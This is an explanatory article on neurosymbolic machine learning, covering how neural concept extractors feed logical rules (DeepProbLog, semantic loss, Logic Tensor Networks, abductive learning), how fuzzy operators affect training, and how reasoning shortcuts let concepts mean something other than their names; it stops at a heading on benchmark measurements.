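# Neurosymbolic machine learning as a route to transparency and control: promises and results

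## What neurosymbolic systems are and what is claimed for them

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic components such as logical rules, programs, solvers and proof checkers, which work on discrete statements by fixed procedures. The network typically handles messy input such as images or text, and the symbolic part does the reasoning or checking. Supporters expect the combination to be easier to inspect, correct and constrain than a network alone.

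Researchers disagree about what counts as neurosymbolic AI. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, found no generally accepted formal definition and proposed one that combines a logic function, which determines which combinations of statements are allowed, with a belief function, which gives each combination a weight. Inference then means multiplying the two and adding up the results. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, take a more practical approach and reserve the name for systems that join a neural network to something like a solver or a set of logical rules. By that definition, a language model does not qualify merely because its inputs and outputs are words. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, makes the same distinction.

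### End-to-end networks and why they are hard to read

A neural network processes numbers through a series of layers. The first layer takes numbers describing the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. Training compares the final output with the right answer on many examples and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. An end-to-end network learns the whole path from input to output, with no human-defined step in between. Given enough dashcam images labelled "stop" or "go", such a network learns to produce the right label, even though the labels never mention traffic lights.

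Anyone with access to a neural network can look up every number in it, but the numbers do not correspond to human concepts. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) distinguish localist representations, in which each concept has its own identifier, from distributed ones, in which a concept is a vector of continuous values. Neural networks mostly use distributed representations, so there is usually no single place to look for a concept such as "red light".

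This density also lets large language models store far more concepts than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. A space with *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *d*. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that forcing each direction to carry a single meaning would cut the number of concepts from exponential to linear in *d*. On this argument, making a large network readable at every point would also make it much weaker.

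Most work on explaining such networks therefore starts from the finished model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training to a model that was not designed to be readable. Probing, for example, trains a small extra classifier to test whether a property, such as the presence of a red light, can be recovered from the network's internal numbers. Yang objects that the approximation errors of such tools get mixed up with what they report about the network.

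A faithful explanation describes the computation that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a heat map might highlight the traffic light in an image when the network had responded to the brake lights of the car ahead. Yang proposes testing faithfulness by changing the intermediate value that the explanation cites and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If "red light" is the true reason for stopping and the road is otherwise clear, switching that value off should turn "stop" into "go". Delvecchio and colleagues complain that the field blurs a related distinction between methods in which rules constrain the output and methods that reconstruct a believable line of reasoning afterwards.

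### Symbols, rules and the driving example

A symbol is a discrete token with a name and an intended meaning. The simplest formal language for combining symbols is propositional logic, which *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes as dealing in simple declarative statements that are either true or false. Connectives combine these into larger statements: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (one or both), ⇒ for "if … then" and ⇔ for "exactly when".

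First-order logic adds variables, so that one rule covers any number of cases. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give this example:

grandfather(X, Y) ← father(X, Z) ∧ mother(Z, Y)

X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the mother of Y. From this rule and the facts that John is Mary's father and Mary is Tom's mother, it follows that John is Tom's grandfather. Logical inference derives new statements from old ones by steps like this. Each step can be checked, and the rule works equally well for people who were unknown when it was written.

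The running example in much of the literature is a car that decides whether to stop. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, used it with three concepts, meaning named, human-defined properties of the input: red light, green light and pedestrian. In words, the car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go. In logic:

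(pedestrian ∨ red) ⇔ stop

This two-way version comes from Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, who tie the example to BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. The 2023 paper had the one-way arrow, (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇒ stop, under which a car that never moved would break no rule. With the two-way arrow the concepts settle the decision in every case:

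| Pedestrian | Red light | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | go |
| no | yes | stop |
| yes | no | stop |
| yes | yes | stop |

Green appears nowhere in the rule, though the system still predicts it.

A neurosymbolic version of the car has two stages. A concept extractor, an ordinary neural network, turns the image into a probability for each concept. In Marconato and colleagues' example, it gives 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. A reasoning layer then applies the rule to these probabilities to derive a decision, here most likely "stop". Such a system is usually trained only on images labelled "stop" or "go". Labels for the concepts themselves, known as concept supervision, cost extra and are often missing. Without them, the system has to learn the link between the symbol "red" and actual red lights, called grounding, indirectly from getting the decisions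 right. It can therefore learn reasoning shortcuts, in which the decisions are correct but the concepts mean something other than intended.

### From logical neurons to hybrid systems

Neural-network research was tied to logic from the start. The 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that launched the study of artificial neurons was titled *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Symbolic and neural-network researchers split after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence got its name as a field. They founded separate conferences and journals, and d'Avila Garcez thinks this separation slowed both sides down.

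The symbolic side led at first. John McCarthy wanted programs that would reason about everyday matters in formal logic, and by the 1980s companies were using expert systems, which applied rules that engineers wrote with the help of specialists. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, give three reasons why this programme ran into difficulty: almost no application has a complete body of written knowledge, few statements about the world are true without exception, and much important information arrives as raw sensor data. A black-and-white image of just 16 × 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible states, too many for anyone to write rules for by hand. Probabilistic logics dealt with some of the uncertainty but had the same problem of scale.

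Hybrids date from the 1990s. KBANN, which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published in 1994, inserted if–then rules into a neural network and extracted rules from it after training. In 1999, CILP combined logic programming with backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight should change. These hybrids remained a specialist interest while deep learning transformed image and speech recognition from the 2010s on. By 2020 d'Avila Garcez and Lamb were calling neurosymbolic AI the "third wave", after expert systems and deep learning. They also discussed the computer scientist Henry Kautz's scale of six types of integration. It runs from ordinary deep learning with symbols as input and output to full symbolic reasoning inside a neural network, which no system had then achieved for combinatorial problems.

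Where the symbolic part sits matters more for transparency and control. In the driving example, a neural network handles perception and passes its output to a rule layer. The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, a 2018 programming language that attaches neural networks to probabilistic logic. A second family imposes rules on outputs. Some of its methods penalize violations during training, but the finished system can still commit them (a soft constraint). Others build the system so that it cannot break the rules as applied to its own interpretation of the input (a hard constraint). In a third family, the system learns the rules or programs themselves, and people read them. Delvecchio and colleagues sort the literature similarly, into rule enforcement, rule mining and program synthesis.

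The newest family pairs language models with solvers and proof checkers. In Logic-LM, one of the systems Belle and Marcus list, a language model translates a problem from English into logical formulas and a conventional solver works out the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with a search for formal proofs, which the proof checker Lean verifies. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard symbolic tools as already central to developing frontier models.

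### The advocates' case

Transparency is the degree to which a person can see and follow how a system reached its output; many authors call it interpretability. Control is the ability to predictably change or limit what a system does by acting on its concepts, rules or permitted outputs. Advocates of neurosymbolic systems promise both, though their arguments differ.

d'Avila Garcez starts from a cycle: extract readable rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about them, put the consolidated knowledge back, and train further. His summary of the recipe is "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". Belle and Marcus start from what they see as the defects of purely neural models, among them that nobody can tell how they reach a prediction, that expert knowledge is hard to add, and that nothing stops them from predicting outcomes that violate a constraint. They consider neurosymbolic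 methods probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and warn against treating them as a "magic bullet" for trustworthiness.

The broadest statement comes from seventeen researchers, d'Avila Garcez among them. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, place any system on four scales, whose initials give the framework its name:

- Reasoning runs from implicit pattern-matching to formal logical deduction.
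- Assurances concern whether a system meets its stated requirements. At one end someone has to test it from outside; at the other its design guarantees compliance.
- Interfacing covers traffic in both directions between system and user. Explanation flows out and guidance flows in, through anything from raw network vectors to symbols with fixed meanings.
- Learning is about how data and prior knowledge shape behaviour, from systems that learn nothing, through those that learn from data alone, to those that keep revising their knowledge as they go.

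Chiatti and colleagues first consider predicting missing links in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as connections between items. One group of methods turns each item into a vector and treats closeness between vectors as evidence of a link. Another group, which includes AnyBURL, learns explicit rules, for instance about which drugs, genes and symptoms go together. Chiatti and colleagues rate the rule learners higher on assurances and interfacing, and the vector methods higher on learning. These ratings are qualitative, and the paper leaves concrete metrics to later work.

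The case for neurosymbolic systems consists of five testable claims, and some can hold without the others. For example, a filter added to an end-to-end network may guarantee that outputs obey a rule without making the network any easier to understand.

1. A person can trace each output to named concepts. For the car, that means pointing to "red light, 0.9" and a one-line rule instead of millions of weights. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, from November 2026, makes the same promise for a welding inspection system still under construction. On finding pores in a weld, the system is supposed to follow its graph of welding rules back to a likely cause, such as too fast a travel speed.

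2. The trace is faithful. Where a reasoning layer derives the output, the trace records the derivation itself. Marra and colleagues limit the claim to that stage, since the trace does not explain how the network arrived at 0.9. Rules that someone extracts from a network after training are a different matter. They are post-hoc explanations, and d'Avila Garcez wants each set to come with a measured fidelity, meaning how closely the rules match the network they describe.

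3. People can correct the system through its concepts and rules. An engineer who sees that the "red light" was a shop sign could set that concept to false and get a new decision, or could rewrite the rule. d'Avila Garcez adds what-if questions, such as what smallest change to the conditions would push the probability of a conclusion below 0.5. In the Penn State project, operators are to be able to override what the network flags, and engineers to add rules as they learn them. The test is whether a correction fixes the error it aims at without causing others.

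4. Outputs obey the stated rules. Chiatti and colleagues describe layers that give zero probability to any output that may violate a constraint, which is a much stronger promise than a training penalty. Counting violations is the obvious check, preferably on inputs unlike the training data, where Belle and Marcus expect purely neural models to degrade.

5. Learned parts can serve again in other tasks. d'Avila Garcez's example is the relation "greater than". A system that learns from pictures of block towers that the relation carries over (if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A exceeds C) should be able to apply the same rule to handwritten digits, where nothing in the images shows which digit is larger. For the car, Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the trained concept extractor into an ambulance and adding one rule, (emergency ∧ ¬pedestrian) ⇒ go, so that in an emergency it may pass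 a red light if nobody is on the road. The concepts stay as they were, and only the rules change.

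## How network outputs are passed through logical rules

The car in the driving example gets from an image to a decision in five steps:

1. The input is a dashcam image.
2. The concept extractor computes a probability for each concept: 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light.
3. Multiplying these gives a probability for every combination of concepts, such as "red light, no pedestrian, no green light".
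4. The reasoning layer works out which decision the rule allows for each combination, and adds up the probabilities separately for "stop" and "go".
5. The output is the decision with the higher total.

Marconato and colleagues write the calculation as one formula:

p(y | x) = (1/Z) Σ_c 1[(c, y) satisfies the rules] p(c | x)

- x is the input image and y a possible output, here "stop" or "go".
- c is one complete combination of concept values. Three yes-or-no concepts give eight combinations, and Σ_c means adding up over all of them.
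- p(c | x) is the probability that the concept extractor gives to combination c for this image.
- 1[…] is a switch. It equals 1 if the combination and the output together obey the rules, and 0 if they do not.
- Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1.

The rule (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇔ stop allows "go" only if there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. The probability of that is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which leaves 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 for "stop". The green light does not affect the result because it does not appear in the rule.

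In this case Z is 1, since every combination allows exactly one decision. Z matters when the rules allow more than one. Under the one-way rule (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇒ stop, a car facing an empty road and no red light may either stop or go, so the 0.08 probability of this combination counts towards both. The totals are then 1.00 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go", and dividing by Z = 1.08 gives about 0.93 and 0.07.

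The figure of 0.92 also depends on treating the two concepts as independent. Pedestrians tend to cross when cars have a red light, and the true probability of "stop" could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1, depending on how the two concepts are correlated. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice. Some neurosymbolic systems let concepts depend on one another directly, and in DeepProbLog a programmer can link them through a shared cause.

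### The trace

A user who asks why the car stopped could see this:

| Stage | Record |
|---|---|
| Concepts | red light 0.90, pedestrian 0.20, green light 0.10 |
| Rule | (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇔ stop |
| Cases for "stop" | red light only 0.72; both 0.18; pedestrian only 0.02 |
| Cases for "go" | neither 0.08 |
| Decision | stop, 0.92 |

Anyone can redo this arithmetic by hand and see which concept mattered most. Without the red light, the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.20, while without the pedestrian it would fall only to 0.90. The red light also matters more for small changes. Adding 0.01 to the red-light probability adds 0.008 to the probability of "stop", while adding 0.01 to the pedestrian probability adds 0.001. These ratios, 0.8 and 0.1, are the slopes (or gradients) of the output with respect to each concept, which training also uses.

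### Learning concepts from output labels alone

The standard demonstration is an arithmetic task that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each training example is a pair of images labelled only with their sum. Nobody tells the system which digit is in which image. The program needs a single rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2

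Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is the sum of X2 and Y2. Here "digit" is a neural predicate, a logical statement whose probability comes from a neural network. For each image, the network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit.

Suppose a pair of images has the label 5. Six readings fit: 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 3 + 2, 4 + 1 and 5 + 0. The system multiplies the two digit probabilities for each reading and adds the six products to get the probability that the sum is 5. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability. The slope for "the first image is a 3" is the probability that the second image is a 2, so a higher probability of 2 for the second image gives a stronger push towards 3 for the first. The digits 6 to 9 have a slope of zero, and their probabilities shrink as others grow because the ten probabilities for an image must add up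 to 1. Backpropagation uses these slopes to compute the slopes for the network's weights.

The sum of a single pair of digits usually doesn't identify them, but a sum of 0 must come from two zeros and a sum of 18 from two nines. Once the network recognizes zeros, a pair with one zero and a sum of 7 serves as a labelled example of a 7.

DeepProbLog automates this for any program in its language. It collects the rules relevant to the question, rewrites them as one propositional formula, and compiles that into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes. Probabilities enter at the bottom of the circuit, which multiplies them at each "and" and adds them at each "or", whose branches the compiler has made mutually exclusive. Each node holds the slopes of its probability along with the probability itself, so one pass computes both. The logic needs access only to the network's outputs.

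Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a game that closely resembles the driving rule. A player flips two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network has to learn to recognize heads from images, given only wins and losses. At one point in training, it assigns heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the probability of a red ball is 0.5. The probability of winning is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96, and its slopes with respect to these three probabilities are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.08. If the player won, training raises all three probabilities, the first coin's most.

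In a harder version with one coin and two urns, the system was trained on 256 games and tested on 64 others. It predicted every outcome correctly, and its networks had learned to recognize both the coins and the colours of the balls. Output labels can therefore be enough to teach the intended concepts, but they are not always, a problem known as reasoning shortcuts.

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, compared two neurosymbolic systems on the addition task with an end-to-end network that had to learn addition as well as digits. The figures are the percentages of correct sums on test images:

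| Training examples | End-to-end network | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 | 95.95 | 97.20 | 98.04 |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 | 70.59 | 92.18 | 93.49 |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 | 47.19 | 95.16 | 95.37 |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 | 2.07 | 87.21 | 88.21 |

The rule helps most when data are scarce, which is unsurprising because it supplies half of the task. The last two columns are harder to compare. Badreddine and colleagues took DeepProbLog's figures from earlier published results. Their own system got stuck at the start in about one run in five, so they averaged the best 10 of 15 runs for both their system and the end-to-end network.

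### Four ways to use the rules

DeepProbLog is one of four designs that Marconato and colleagues compare. All four use the same kind of concept extractor, and when its predictions are completely certain, they all learn from or apply the rules as ordinary logic. They differ in how they handle uncertain predictions and in whether they keep the rules after training.

| Design | What happens in training | Are the rules present when the model runs? | What a user can inspect |
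|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic (DeepProbLog) | Raises the total probability of the concept combinations that fit the label | Yes | Concept probabilities, rules and the full sum |
| Semantic loss | Adds a penalty when predictions are likely to break the rules | No | Predicted concepts, but no derivation of the output |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Raises the degree to which predictions make the rules true | Yes | The most probable concepts, the rules, and the degree of truth of any formula |
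| Abductive learning | Corrects the concepts to fit the label, then trains on the corrections | Yes | Predicted concepts, rules, and the corrections made during training |

**Semantic loss.** *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) sums the probabilities of all truth assignments that satisfy a formula, essentially as DeepProbLog does. This is known as weighted model counting. The method then adds the negative logarithm of the sum, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the network's ordinary training loss. In the car example, if the concepts give "stop" a probability of 0.92, the penalty before weighting is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.08 when the label is "stop" and −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 when the label is "go".

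A network can learn from the penalty even without labels. Xu and colleagues gave a digit classifier only 100 labelled images, many unlabelled ones, and the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. Accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38%.

After training, however, the rules are no longer applied. The network predicts the decision alongside the concepts rather than from them, so it may report a red light at 0.9 and still output "go". Changing the reported concept would not change the decision. How often trained networks still break the rules depends on the task. In one test, Xu and colleagues had a small network find the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. Semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 6.99% to 69.89%, so about three in ten were still invalid. The advantage is that the finished model runs as fast as any other network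 of its size. Marra and colleagues count the loss of an inspectable reasoning step as a reason to keep the rules explicit.

**Logic Tensor Networks.** This design uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Ordinary arithmetic replaces the logical connectives. In the version that Badreddine and colleagues recommend, for truth degrees a and b:

- "not a" is 1 − a
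- "a and b" is ab
- "a or b" is a + b − ab
- "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab

A kind of average replaces "for all" in the rules, and training adjusts the network to make the whole set of rules as true as possible. The method does not need to go through every combination of concepts, which can save a lot of computing. However, Marconato and colleagues note that training is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

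When the model runs, it first selects the most probable combination of concepts and then the output that best satisfies the rules. For the car, the concepts are "red light, no pedestrian, no green light", so the output is "stop". The trace is simpler than DeepProbLog's, but it omits the 0.2 probability of a pedestrian.

Fuzzy rules also allow exceptions. Badreddine and colleagues give an example that combines the rule that smoking causes cancer with a record of a smoker who does not have cancer. The two cannot both be true in classical logic, but in fuzzy logic the conflict only lowers the score.

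Users can also query a trained model with formulas that were not among its rules. Badreddine and colleagues trained a model on measurements of 200 crabs, with the rule that no crab is both blue and orange. During training they asked whether every blue crab is non-orange, and the degree of truth rose as it should. But a high degree of truth does not prove that a statement follows from the rules. They showed this with a model whose only rule was "A or B". A does not follow from this rule, since B alone might be true, yet all ten training runs ended with both A and B fully true. Only a separate search for a counterexample found the case in which A is false and B is true.

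**Abductive learning.** Abduction means reasoning backwards from a result to something that would explain it. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes a procedure in which the network predicts definite concepts and a reasoning module checks whether they lead to the correct output under the rules. If they do not, the module lists all the concept combinations that would, selects the one closest to the network's prediction, and trains the network as though that combination were true.

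Suppose the network reads two digits as 4 and 5, but the label gives their sum as 8. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, and two of them, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4, change only one digit. The system has to choose a pair, and if it picks 3 + 5 when the images show two fours, the network receives two wrong labels. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* identifies this as a central weakness, since only one candidate is right and all the others can mislead training. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) studies which of several fitting explanations training settles on. It cites a 2024 theorem by Zombori and colleagues showing that a simple classifier trained on sets of acceptable labels settles on the acceptable labels that were most probable at the start. The network's initial state can therefore determine what its concepts mean.

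Still, the method can work with very little supervision. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) reports an experiment with images of handwritten equations, labelled only as positive or negative examples. The individual digits and operators had no labels, yet the network became better at recognizing them during training.

Abductive learning can use any reasoning program because it doesn't need to pass gradients through the logic. Unlike the other designs, it also produces a list of the concept labels the network trained on, which a person can check against the images.

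### Why equivalent rules can train a network differently

A programmer can write the same rule in several ways. "There is a red light or a pedestrian" is true in exactly the same situations as "there is a red light, or there is a pedestrian and no red light", so a system that adds up the probabilities of those situations gets 0.92 either way. Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the same for any two logically equivalent rules.

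Fuzzy logic works through a formula piece by piece and does not keep track of whether two pieces mention the same concept. With the operators above, the first wording gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. In the second, "pedestrian and no red light" comes to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the whole comes to 0.9 + 0.02 − 0.018 = 0.902. The slopes differ more:

| Wording | Degree of truth | Slope for red light | Slope for pedestrian |
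|---|---|---|---|
| red ∨ pedestrian | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| red ∨ (pedestrian ∧ ¬red) | 0.902 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The two wordings of the rule are logically equivalent, but the second gives the network a training signal only a tenth as strong for recognizing the pedestrian.

The same thing happens with "for all". Badreddine and colleagues compare "every item that meets condition M has property P" with "for every item, if it meets M, then it has P". In their example, only two of the three items meet M, and those two have P to degrees 0.7 and 0.8. The first statement is true to degree 0.75, the average of those two values. The second is true to degree 0.83, because the average also includes the item that doesn't meet M, for which the rule counts as fully true.

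Other operators can remove the training signal altogether. Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic, computes "a or b" as a + b, capped at 1, and "a and b" as a + b − 1, with a floor of 0. A classifier that is undecided between three classes gives each a probability of 1/3. If the rule that exactly one class is right is written as "at least one is true, and no two are both true", it comes out fully true. If it is written as a list of the three permitted cases, it comes out fully false. A small shift of probability from one class to another changes neither score, so the rule provides no training signal. Xu and colleagues found this problem when they tried the first wording on digit images. The score stayed within 0.01 of fully true, and tuning did not produce useful supervision.

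van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, examined a large number of such operators and found many of them, including some of the best known, unsuitable for training. Under the Łukasiewicz version of "for all", only one in n! possible inputs gives any signal, where n is the number of cases that the rule covers. For ten cases, that is one in about 3.6 million. Taking the minimum for "and" sends the whole signal to a single input.

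Their example of a good choice is an image in which one object is probably a chair (0.9) and another is probably part of it (0.95). The network gives the second object 0.5 for cushion and 0.1 for armrest. The rule is that parts of a chair are cushions or armrests. With the product operators, the rule pushes most strongly (0.77) towards "cushion", which is what a person would conclude, but it also pushes (0.43) towards the first object not being a chair. Either change would satisfy the rule, and the operators determine how the push is divided between them.

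van Krieken and colleagues got the largest improvements from unconventional mixtures of operators that no longer obey the usual laws of logic. This weakens the case for fuzzy logic as a transparent method. A person can read the rule, but the network trained on a numerical stand-in for it, and the best stand-ins for learning may be poor guides to what the rule means.

### Where the trace ends

For the three designs that keep their rules, the trace covers every step from the concepts to the output. Whether a person can follow it depends partly on its length. The car's trace has four cases, but adding two-digit numbers to get 99 involves 100 possible pairs, and a readable display would have to leave most of them out. Marra and colleagues therefore call such systems interpretable by design only if the complexity of the reasoning is bounded and the concepts mean the same thing in the network and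 in the rules.

None of the four designs explains how the network arrived at its concepts. In DeepProbLog's addition task, a person can read the one-line rule but not the digit classifier, which has about 44,000 parameters. The car's trace would look the same if the network had responded to a shop sign. The programmer also chooses the concept's name. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended version of the original paper, describes the digit classifier's output as a "latent representation" because the training data are labelled only with sums.

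To explain how the network produced its output, a user needs the same tools as for any other neural network. Marra and colleagues mention training replacement models and searching the network for circuits, groups of components that together carry out a particular computation. These methods give post-hoc explanations, so a full account of why the car stopped would combine an exact derivation of "stop" from "red light 0.90" with an approximate explanation of the 0.90.

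## When the symbols do not mean what their names say

A network trained only on "stop" and "go" labels can learn any interpretation of the images that leads to the right decisions. A wrong interpretation that does this is called a reasoning shortcut. If the network learns one, the trace still shows "red light" next to the number.

The worry about names is much older than neurosymbolic systems. In the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized programmers who named a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed it understood something. He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did. Those programmers could at least read the procedure. In a neurosymbolic system, people write the rules with each name's intended meaning in mind, but training determines what the network attaches to the name.

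### Two sums and sixty readings

Suppose a model has to learn digits from two training examples. One shows a 4 and a 5 and is labeled 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2 and is labeled 5. The rule is ordinary addition. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets both examples right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The mistake shows only on new pairs, such as a 2 and a 4, for which this model answers 7 instead of 6.

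The model can fit the training data by reading the 4 and the 5 as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives ten possibilities, and the 3 and the 2 as any two that add up to 5, which gives six. Even if it looks at each image separately and always reads the same digit the same way, 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit, and only one of them is correct.

The formal definition, which Marconato and colleagues gave in 2023, has two parts. A concept extractor p_θ(C | X) is a reasoning shortcut if

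L(p_θ, D, K) = max_θ′ L(p_θ′, D, K)  and  p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

- θ stands for the network's weights, D for the training data and K for the rules.
- L is the average logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the correct outputs. Training tries to make it as large as possible.
- C stands for the concepts that the network predicts from the input X, G for the true ones, and p* for their true distribution.

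The first part means that no other weights would fit the training labels better. The second means that the concepts are wrong anyway. A network that misreads digits because it has had too little training does not have a shortcut, since more training would improve its score. A network that has learned a shortcut already has the best possible score, so the labels give no signal for correcting its concepts.

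Weaker labels make the mismatch between symbols and their names worse. Marra and colleagues describe a version of the addition task with three images, where the only supervision is that the first two digits add up to the third. A system that reads every image as a 0 satisfies this constraint, because 0 + 0 = 0.

### Pedestrians reported as red lights

The driving rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike, since either one means "stop". A network that reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian therefore decides correctly on every image, even if the training data include every possible combination of the two. The trouble starts in the ambulance that reuses the concept extractor and may pass red lights in an emergency if it detects no pedestrian:

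| On the road | Concepts reported | Ordinary driving | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | go | go |
| red light | red light | stop | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | go, towards the pedestrian |
| both | red light | stop | go, towards the pedestrian |

The emergency rule is correct, and the ambulance applies it correctly to the concepts it receives.

The shortcut also causes problems while the car still drives normally. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the system's explanation lists a red light as the reason. An engineer could formally prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would not cover real pedestrians, because that variable stays false when people cross the road. If developers later add a "stop sign" concept that also means "stop", the network may merge it with "red light", which it already confuses with pedestrians.

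Shortcuts undermine a model's explanations and the ability to correct or reuse its concepts, but they leave other promised benefits intact. Marconato and colleagues stress that the decisions remain as accurate as before and still follow the rules, so a shortcut is harmless where only those decisions matter.

### Four causes

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues derived a formula for the number of readings that fit a task. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the output that the rules assign to a combination. A reading α fits if

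β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that fit, minus one for the correct reading. The formula assumes that each image settles which concepts are present and that each combination of concepts leads to exactly one output. It shows four causes:

- The rules determine β. If the output is 2C₁ + C₂ for two yes-or-no concepts, each of the four combinations has its own output and no shortcut is possible. If the output is C₁ ∨ C₂, three combinations share one.
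- The training data determine which combinations g the reading has to get right.
- The loss function can add further conditions, for instance that the concepts must contain enough information to redraw the image.
- The network's architecture limits which readings α it can learn. A network that looks at each digit separately cannot swap the first digit with the second.

In the car example, the number of possible readings grows quickly as symbols are added. With only the red light and the pedestrian, three of the four combinations mean "stop", and the network may report each of them as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings. With the green light included, six combinations mean "stop" and two mean "go", which gives 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624. These numbers already assume that the training data contain every combination, so collecting more images would not reduce them.

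### Counting shortcuts before training

Checking every reading individually quickly becomes impossible. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of test tasks, and countrss, a program that counts the readings. Countrss translates the conditions on a reading into a logical formula and uses existing software to count the formula's solutions, approximately if the task is large. Developers can run it before training a model.

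Their demonstration uses images of three bits, each 0 or 1. In one task, the output is true if all three bits are 1 (AND). In the other, it is true if an odd number of them are 1 (XOR). The program found these numbers of readings:

| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight cases | 6 | 24 |
| One case, output true | 48 | 192 |
| One case, output false | 336 | 192 |

Bortolotti and colleagues call all of these readings shortcuts, but the counts include the correct one. With every case in the training data, AND has 5 shortcuts and XOR has 23.

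There are six ways to match the three reported bits to the three real ones. For each bit, the network can report the true value, the opposite value, always 0 or always 1, which makes 4³ = 64 possibilities and 6 × 64 = 384 readings. With all eight cases, AND leaves only the six reorderings, because any wrong value would make some output wrong. XOR also allows the network to flip two of the three bits, because that doesn't change whether the number of 1s is odd. There are three ways to flip two bits and one way to flip none, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 readings.

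The count covers only readings that always give the same output for the same concepts. A network can also mix readings by assigning each a probability, such as 0.5 to each of two, so two fitting readings allow infinitely many mixtures. For systems based on probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that, under the same assumptions, a task with no unmixed shortcuts has no mixed ones either.

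A count also cannot predict how often training will end in a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues measured this by training networks on three-bit XOR and digit addition, with all combinations in the training data, until they had 30 models of each kind that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Every XOR model had learned a shortcut. On addition, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When they changed the networks to process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero in every case.

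This explains why DeepProbLog could learn the digits from their sums in the original experiment. It used one classifier for both images, and the training data covered all the sums. Marconato and colleagues also describe a guarantee for such cases, which Wang and colleagues proved in 2023. It applies if the rule gives a different output for each pair of identical digits, as addition does (0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2). The concept error rate must then fall to zero as the output error rate does, but it may fall only as fast as the square root of the output error rate. Up to a constant factor, a model that gets 1% of the sums wrong could therefore get 10% of the digits wrong.

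### What the benchmark measured

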